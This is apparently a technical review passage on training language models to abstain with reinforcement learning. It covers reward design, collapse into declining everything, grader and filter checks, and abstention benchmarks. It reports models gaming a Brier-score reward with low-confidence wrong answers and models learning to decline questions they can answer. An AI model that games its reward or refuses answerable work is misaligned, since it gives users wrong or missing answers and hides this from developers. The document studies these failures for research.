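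For the first half of training, half the questions use a binary reward instead. On those questions, groups without a correct answer produce no update, so they can't push the model towards abstaining. The other questions keep some abstentions in the rollouts. In the second half of training, every question uses the new reward. Each cell below gives the correct, wrong and declined shares on Natural Questions.

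| Training | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 38.7% / 55.3% / 6.0% | 23.0% / 44.5% / 32.5% |
| Binary reward | 56.3% / 43.7% / 0% | 37.0% / 63.0% / 0% |
| Fixed three-way reward | 34.9% / 11.5% / 53.6% | 11.9% / 5.1% / 83.0% |
| KARL | 42.7% / 16.7% / 40.6% | 26.3% / 24.2% / 49.5% |

KARL recovers many correct answers that the fixed reward loses, but it also produces more errors. It ranks first for both models on the paper's combined measure of reliability. If each error subtracts as much as a correct answer adds, KARL scores higher for Llama (26.0 against 23.4) but lower for Qwen (2.1 against 6.8).

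The method also needs hard questions. Llama, trained only on questions it already got right about 90% of the time, ended up declining 0.5% of questions and getting 51.0% wrong. Almost every group contained a correct answer, so abstaining almost never earned anything.

### Why the pull towards the original model fades

Che and colleagues prove that a model which starts by answering nearly every question can still end up declining them all, even with a KL penalty, which pulls the model back towards its starting version.

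Let h again be the probability that the model answers a problem, and let m = p − λ(1 − p) be the average reward for answering it. The model earns hm on average. Training changes h through its log-odds, v = log(h/(1 − h)), and a small increase in v raises h by h(1 − h) times as much. The gradient of hm with respect to v is therefore h(1 − h)m.

The KL penalty depends on h too, so the same factor appears in its pull. With weight β and original log-odds v₀, the two forces add up to

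h(1 − h) · [m − β(v − v₀)]

The bracket sets the direction of the change, and the factor in front of it sets the speed. That factor is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time, and 0.00001 when it answers once in 100,000 tries. As abstention approaches certainty, the reward gradient and the pull back towards the original model both shrink towards zero.

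Inside the bracket, the pull grows slowly with distance. A model that falls from answering 88% of the time to once in 100,000 has moved 13.5 units in log-odds. With a typical β of 0.001, the pull is 0.0135, which is small compared with an m of −1 or −2. The total KL penalty is also limited. For a model that began by answering 88% of the time, the penalty for declining everything is 2.12β, or about 0.002 points per problem. A KL penalty computed in the reverse direction would grow without limit, but standard training doesn't use it.

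None of this would matter if the model could adjust each problem separately. Where p is above the threshold, m is positive and the model would learn to answer. Che and colleagues show that collapse in their setting requires three conditions together:

- Answering everything must lose points on average, which is the same as a penalty above Bottman and Oblomkov's critical value.
- The decisions on different problems must depend on a shared internal signal with a limited range, so that losses on hard problems also lower the answer rate on easy ones.
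- Abstention must be an action the model chooses during training.

The model can eventually learn to tell easy problems from hard ones and start answering again. But with h near zero it rarely attempts anything, so this can take far longer than a normal training run. Meanwhile, the average reward climbs from a negative value towards zero, and a developer who watches only that curve sees steady improvement.

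### How rare answers turn any penalty into 1

Dividing by the group's standard deviation adds a separate problem. Once a model abstains nearly always, a group that produces an update usually has one answer and G − 1 abstentions. If the answer earns r, the group's mean is r/G and its standard deviation is |r|√(G − 1)/G. The answer's advantage is then

+√(G − 1) if it is right, −√(G − 1) if it is wrong

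The size of r cancels out, so in a group of eight the advantage is +2.65 or −2.65 whether the penalty for an error is 1 point or 9. The average push towards answering is proportional to 2p − 1, which is positive when p is above one half. Once answers are rarer than about one per group, any penalty therefore has the same effect as a penalty of 1.

With λ = 4.5, the threshold should be 0.82, but here it drops to 0.5. On a problem that the model solves 70% of the time, an answer loses 0.65 points on average, yet the updates from these groups favour answering. When answers are more common, the division no longer hides the penalty, and the updates favour declining. The model's answer rate on such a problem therefore settles somewhere near 1/G, where G is the group size.

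Dr. GRPO avoids this by leaving out the division. Filtering out groups with equal rewards doesn't help. Che and colleagues prove that it leaves the average push per rollout unchanged.

### Silence on questions the model can answer

To test the collapse on real models, Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on factual questions with λ = 4.5. The model was right only 15% to 35% of the time on 80% of the questions, and at least 90% of the time on the rest. Answering everything would have lost more than two points per question. They restricted the first token of each reply to either "answer" or "refuse" so that they could read the exact probability of answering. They also compared each reply's reward with the plain average of the others in its group, to rule out any effect of dividing by the standard deviation.

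They then tracked 500 held-out questions of the easier kind. Within ten training steps, the median probability of answering them fell from 1.000 to below 0.01 in all three runs, and by step 8,000 it was at most 0.00002. When forced to answer, the model was still right 94% to 97% of the time, and at 95% accuracy each answer would have earned 0.725 points on average.

The collapse came from the reward signal on the hard questions. In a control run that was identical except that these questions contributed no reward signal, the median stayed at 1.000 throughout. In the collapsed models, the reward gradient was zero and the gradient of the KL penalty was below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. In the control at the same step, the reward gradient was 108.

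A single run with a 7B model collapsed just as fast, although it began by answering only about half of the easier questions. Its answer rate stayed near 0.01% for roughly 6,000 steps. Some time after step 6,300 it began answering again, and it ended with a median of 1.0 and a mean of 0.65. The smaller models did not recover in this way within 8,000 steps.

### Reporting confidence instead of choosing to decline

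Che and colleagues propose removing abstention from training. As in RLCR, the model answers every question and reports a confidence c between 0 and 1. With Y equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

αY + 1 − (Y − c)²

After training, the developer applies the same confidence cut-off as for RLCR, λ/(1 + λ). The average gradient on the reported confidence c is 2(p − c), which is zero only when c equals the true accuracy p. The gradient has no factor of h(1 − h) because every rollout contains an answer to grade.

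The weight α must be above 1. With α = 0, a model that is right less than half the time can increase its reward by giving wrong answers with low confidence, as happened when Damani and colleagues trained on the Brier score alone. At α = 1, which corresponds to RLCR, training does not push a model with zero accuracy and zero confidence to improve, although the models in the RLCR experiments started well away from that point.

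With α = 2, training on the same mixture of questions raised the 1.5B model's accuracy from 43% to between 68% and 69%. Its confidence initially cleared the cut-off on 47% of the questions it could reliably answer, and by the end of training on 78% to 81%. The single 7B run reached 98%. Che and colleagues measured confidence with a small added component that reads it from the model's internal state. They did not test confidence that the model writes in words, as RLCR's models do.

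### Why some three-way rewards work

Wei and colleagues (TruthRL) and Pan and colleagues (TIAR) used three-way rewards to reduce wrong answers without producing models that decline everything. Che and colleagues see no contradiction because both teams used λ = 1, so replacing the penalty with 1 changes nothing. They also suggest that curated questions or retrieved documents may have kept average accuracy above the threshold.

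That second explanation fits Wei and colleagues' results on CRAG with documents but not those without. Without documents, Llama got only 43% right when it answered everything, below the threshold of 0.5, yet the three-way reward led it to decline only 45% of the questions. An average below the threshold is necessary for the collapse but not sufficient, and this model may have had a better internal signal for telling the questions it would get right from those it would get wrong. Setting λ = 1 does not guarantee that a model will avoid the collapse either, since the *KARL* run that declined everything used that penalty.

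Bottman and Oblomkov suggest that the race could also explain a result in Mohamadi and colleagues' Reinforced Hesitation. On logic puzzles, excessive abstention was temporary at λ = 10 but total at λ = 20.

Che and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They built their training mixtures so that answering everything would lose points, and they used only one family of models and short factual questions. Their proof doesn't cover an ordinary language model in which answers and refusals share all parameters, although their experiments used such models. They also didn't test refusals in free wording, where the model has no fixed point at which to decide whether to answer.

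The GSM8K runs in *Honesty Is a Race* come closer to that case. In those runs, the model worked through the problem before it answered or declined, and at the highest penalty it declined everything despite a KL penalty with a weight of 0.001. The models in these experiments had at most about 8 billion parameters.

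## Checking whether a pipeline pays for abstention

A sensible reward isn't enough by itself, so a reviewer has to check the whole pipeline, preferably in the order it runs, because an early fault makes later numbers meaningless. For example, if the grader can't recognize an abstention, a log based on its verdicts will show no abstentions.

### Grade hand-written replies

A tester can check the reward by writing five replies to one solvable problem: a correct answer, a wrong answer, the abstention phrase from the prompt, a refusal in other words and a reply that stops mid-sentence. The tester then passes each reply through the grader and records the final reward, after any format bonus, length penalty or clamping. If the abstention phrase scores no higher than the wrong answer, training can't favour declining on solvable problems. If it scores as high as the correct answer, training doesn't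 favour answering over abstaining. On an unanswerable problem, the phrase should score higher than any numerical answer.

The test replies should include correct answers in several formats. When Wei and colleagues trained a model on CRAG with their three-way reward but replaced the judging model with a rule-based grader, the trained model declined 96.4% of the questions and got the rest wrong. The rules probably marked correct answers in unexpected wording as errors. One of the checkers Tao and colleagues tested recognized only 39% of correct replies. Under such a grader, a model that is always right is marked correct only 39% of the time, so with λ = 1 it gets a higher average reward by declining.

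### Count the problems and sample the discarded ones

The next step is to count the training problems on which abstaining gets the highest reward. These include unanswerable problems with an abstention as the reference answer. Under a three-way reward, they also include solvable problems on which the model's accuracy is below the confidence threshold. The count covers only problems that reach the update, since a filter may remove some of those in the original file. If the count is zero, nothing in the data favours abstention. A small count may not be enough, as the 1% share in the Hallucination Tax experiment made little difference.

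The missing problems may be among those the difficulty filter removed. To check, a team can draw about 100 removed problems at random from those with a pass rate of zero and find out why the model failed each one. If most are mislabelled, the filter is useful. If many are unanswerable, or sound but too hard, the filter is removing problems that could teach abstention.

Some of these problems may not be too hard for the model. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) studied 218 problems labelled as earning no reward in at least one of five training runs. Given 128 attempts at each, the model solved 116 of them at least once. They found that 8 to 16 attempts are too few to identify hard problems reliably. When they repeated the selection, only 63% to 73% of the problems selected either time were selected both times. They estimate that raising this overlap to 90%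 would take 242 attempts at each problem.

*MagicBeanStalk* (2026) reports that raising gpt-oss-120b's length limit from 16,000 to 64,000 tokens cut the share of hard problems from 33.1% to 10.6%. A reviewer should therefore retry the sample with more attempts and a longer limit before calling any problem too hard.

### Log the rollouts

A useful check during training is the share of rollouts that abstain, logged separately for problems with low, medium and high pass rates. If the share is near zero at the start, the reward has almost no abstentions to reinforce. If it falls towards zero on hard problems, training is removing useful abstentions. If it rises on problems the model usually solves, the model may be moving towards declining everything. Replies cut off at the length limit need a separate count because they aren't abstentions.

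In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) recommend slowing or stopping a run if the refusal rate falls below a set minimum, even if the reward is still rising. But they also recommend filtering out unsolvable prompts, which can remove the problems that would keep the refusal rate up.

A single measurement early in training can mislead. In the runs by Song and colleagues with at least 10% unanswerable problems, the abstention rate of the instruction-tuned models often levelled off within 50 steps, while Qwen2.5-7B took 100 to 150. In four runs on a logic task in *Honesty Is a Race*, the trend reversed, with the share of honest verdicts falling to between 6% and 48% before recovering to between 68% and 85%.

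It also helps to log the average advantage of abstentions, split by pass rate in the same way. Under a three-way reward, this advantage should be positive on questions where the model's pass rate is below the confidence threshold and negative where it is above. If it is never positive, the update is not rewarding abstention. If it is positive before filtering but negative or missing afterwards, the filter is the cause.

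The final check is to tabulate the groups by their mix of correct, wrong and declined replies. In groups with only wrong answers and abstentions, any error penalty favours declining. If these groups are rare or the filter discards them, even a well-chosen reward may have little effect.

### A filter that reverses the reward

Suppose a model abstains on 10% of its attempts at every problem, and the training program samples groups of eight. The step formula from the comparison of replies within a group then gives an average push towards answering of

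7 × 0.9 × 0.1 × (average reward for answering − reward for abstaining)

The first three factors multiply to 0.63. The training set has 10,000 problems of three kinds. The chance that an answer is right is p. Positive numbers in the table favour answering, and negative ones favour declining.

| Problems | p | Reward 1/0 | Reward +1/0/−1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0 | −0.630 |
| 5,000 | 0.5 | +0.315 | 0 |
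| 2,000 | 0.95 | +0.599 | +0.567 |
| Average of all 10,000 | 0.44 | +0.277 | −0.076 |
| Average without the 3,000 never solved | 0.63 | +0.396 | +0.162 |

The three-way reward favours declining on average, but only because of the 3,000 problems that the model never solves. Once a filter removes them, the same reward favours answering. The average advantage of an abstention falls from +0.09 to −0.20, which would show up in the log. These figures assume that the algorithm doesn't divide by the standard deviation. If it does, the average push is about 0.23 towards declining before filtering and 0.39 towards answering afterwards.

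The mix of groups also reveals the problem:

| Replies in the group | All problems | Without the never-solved problems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong answers and abstentions only | 17.4% | 0.5% |
| Correct answers and abstentions only | 8.5% | 12.1% |
| Correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions | 31.1% | 44.4% |
| No abstentions | 43.0% | 43.0% |

A developer could keep the filter and raise the error penalty above 1.69, so that declining would again score higher on average. But the model would then learn to decline the problems it solves half the time, and it would still get no practice on the ones it never solves.

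The averages hide these differences. If the model can tell the three kinds of problem apart, training on the full set with the three-way reward can teach it to decline the never-solved problems and answer the easy ones, even though the average favours declining. The average predicts the model's behaviour best when training on one kind of problem changes its behaviour on the others almost as much, as in the code experiments in *Honesty Is a Race*. As the model learns to separate the problems, its abstention rates on them diverge, and the reviewer has to recalculate the push for each kind.

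### Test the finished model on pairs

A test after training needs unanswerable problems and solvable problems that are too hard for the model, each paired with one it should be able to solve. An unanswerable problem is best paired with its original version, with the missing information restored, and a hard problem with an easier one on the same subject and in the same format. Difficulty depends on the model, so the hard problems should be identified by sampling the finished model many times with a prompt that requires an answer.

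The evaluation should report the shares of correct, wrong and declined replies separately for the solvable and unanswerable halves of the pairs, because a model that declines everything gets a perfect score on the unanswerable half and zero on the solvable half. The share of pairs in which the model declines the unanswerable problem and solves the solvable one combines the two results.

In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested abstention on hard but solvable problems. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with rewards of 1 for a correct answer, c for declining and 0 for an error, and used a sentence in the prompt to tell the model how cautious to be. On AIME problems, switching from the most optimistic sentence to the most cautious one cut errors from 79.1% to 8.9% and lowered correct answers by only 3.1 percentage points. If the model always answered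 with the optimistic sentence, it declined about 73% of the problems with the cautious one, and would have solved only about 4% of those by answering.

A model with a poor result may still be able to recognize when to decline. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models can internally detect whether a problem is solvable but fail to act on it. *Honesty Is a Race* found something similar in ten models that had stopped giving honest verdicts on a logic task. A simple classifier, fitted to the model's internal activations before reinforcement learning, could still distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones. Given a random problem of each kind, it ranked the two correctly at least 92% of the time.

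### What AbstentionBench measures

*AbstentionBench*, from Meta, combines 20 datasets of answerable and unanswerable questions, including more than 35,000 unanswerable ones. The unanswerable questions cover unknown answers, false premises, outdated information, subjective questions, missing context and unclear intent. For three of the mathematics and science sets, the researchers copied answerable questions and deleted everything before the final question, so each unanswerable question has an answerable original. The benchmark doesn't directly test whether a model declines answerable questions that are too hard for it.

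The main measure is recall, the share of unanswerable questions that a model declines. A model that always declines gets 100% recall, so the researchers also report precision, the share of abstentions that are appropriate, and the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. A model that always declines can still score well on F1. If half the questions are unanswerable, it gets 0.67.

The judge that detects abstentions, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, was right on 88% of a hand-labelled sample. If it mistakes answers for abstentions at the same rate as abstentions for answers, a model that never abstains appears to abstain 12% of the time, and a true 20-point drop in the abstention rate appears as a drop of about 15 points. *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) reproduces the judge's prompt, which includes the label that says whether abstention is appropriate. This label may influence the judge's verdicts in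 doubtful cases. A reviewer should check a sample of the verdicts by hand.

The benchmark's best-known result is that two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B, abstained 24% less on average than the instruction-tuned models they came from. The decline extended to mathematics and science. The reasoning models often expressed doubt in their written reasoning but not in their final answers. When s1.1 was allowed to reason for longer, its accuracy rose while its abstention stayed flat or fell. Both models learned to reason mainly by imitating written solutions, so this comparison can't show how verifiable rewards affect abstention.

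Newer models show a similar gap. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared six reasoning models with instruction-tuned versions on questions from *AbstentionBench* and QuestBench, which removes one necessary quantity from each grade-school problem. The reasoning models did worse at declining than at answering, even though the prompt warned that information might be missing. The instruction-tuned models did better at declining, with four of the six pairs accounting for most of the difference.

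The reasoning models often identified the missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning and then kept reasoning. Tsvilodub and colleagues therefore added a reward that discourages reasoning beyond that point. Training with it improved abstention by 14.7% on average and shortened the reasoning by 44%. About 60% of the training questions were unanswerable, so the improvement over the original models may come partly from the data.

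Arora and colleagues improved abstention without training on unanswerable problems. They trained a model on DAPO-Math-17K, and its average F1 on *AbstentionBench* rose from 0.472 with a mildly cautious prompt to 0.677 with the most cautious one. An instruction-tuned model of the same size scored 0.590. Learning to decline hard mathematics problems therefore seems to carry over to unanswerable questions on other subjects. But the F1 score doesn't show how many answerable questions the model declined.

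### Find the choice responsible

Researchers can find out why a model stopped declining to answer by training it again from the same starting point with only one setting changed: the problems, the filter, the grader, the reward or the update rule. The number of training steps, the prompt and the test should stay the same. The comparison needs several random seeds because chance can decide the outcome near a threshold. In *Honesty Is a Race*, two runs with the same settings looked alike for 30 steps, but only one ended mostly honest.

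Changing one setting in the original pipeline may not be enough to make it favour declining. In the 10,000-problem example, a pipeline with a binary reward and the filter has an average push of 0.396 towards answering. Removing the filter alone lowers it to 0.277, and switching to the three-way reward alone lowers it to 0.162. The average favours declining only with both changes. A developer should therefore also start from a pipeline that works and undo one repair at a time.

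If you compare models only from before and after a long training process, you can blame the wrong stage for a loss of abstention. Tu and colleagues counted the factual questions that models left unanswered. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct left 2,492, a version trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 left 76, and a reasoning model trained with reinforcement learning left 63. Imitation alone removed nearly all the abstentions. *AbstentionBench* separates the stages more cleanly by testing Tülu 3, which has published models from each stage of training. Abstention recall generally improved during supervised and preference training, then fell after verifiable-reward training. For questions with missing context, however, the sharp drop came during supervised training.

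Several published experiments change one setting while keeping most of the others fixed:

| Setting changed | Experiment | Share declined |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unanswerable training problems, 0% → 10% | Song and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B on UMWP | 1% → 81% |
| Binary → three-way reward | Wei and colleagues, Llama on CRAG with documents | 0.2% → 24.0% |
| Judging model → rule-based grader | Wei and colleagues, CRAG | 24.0% → 96.4% |
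| Ordinary policy gradient → GracefulRL | Arora and colleagues, Qwen3-1.7B-Base on training problems | 100% → 58% |

In the last experiment, the reward for declining was 0.4 under both update rules. GracefulRL, the method Arora and colleagues propose, maximizes a weighted sum of the log probability of a correct answer and the log probability of avoiding an error. This keeps the push towards correct answers from fading when the model declines almost everything. At the end of training, the model trained with GracefulRL solved 21% of the problems, while the one trained with the ordinary method solved none.

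No published experiment appears to measure how the difficulty filter alone affects abstention. A direct test would train two models with a three-way reward on a set that includes many problems they never solve. One run would keep only groups with both correct and incorrect replies, and the other would keep every group with differing rewards. If the filter matters as much as the example suggests, the second model should decline more of the problems it can't solve.
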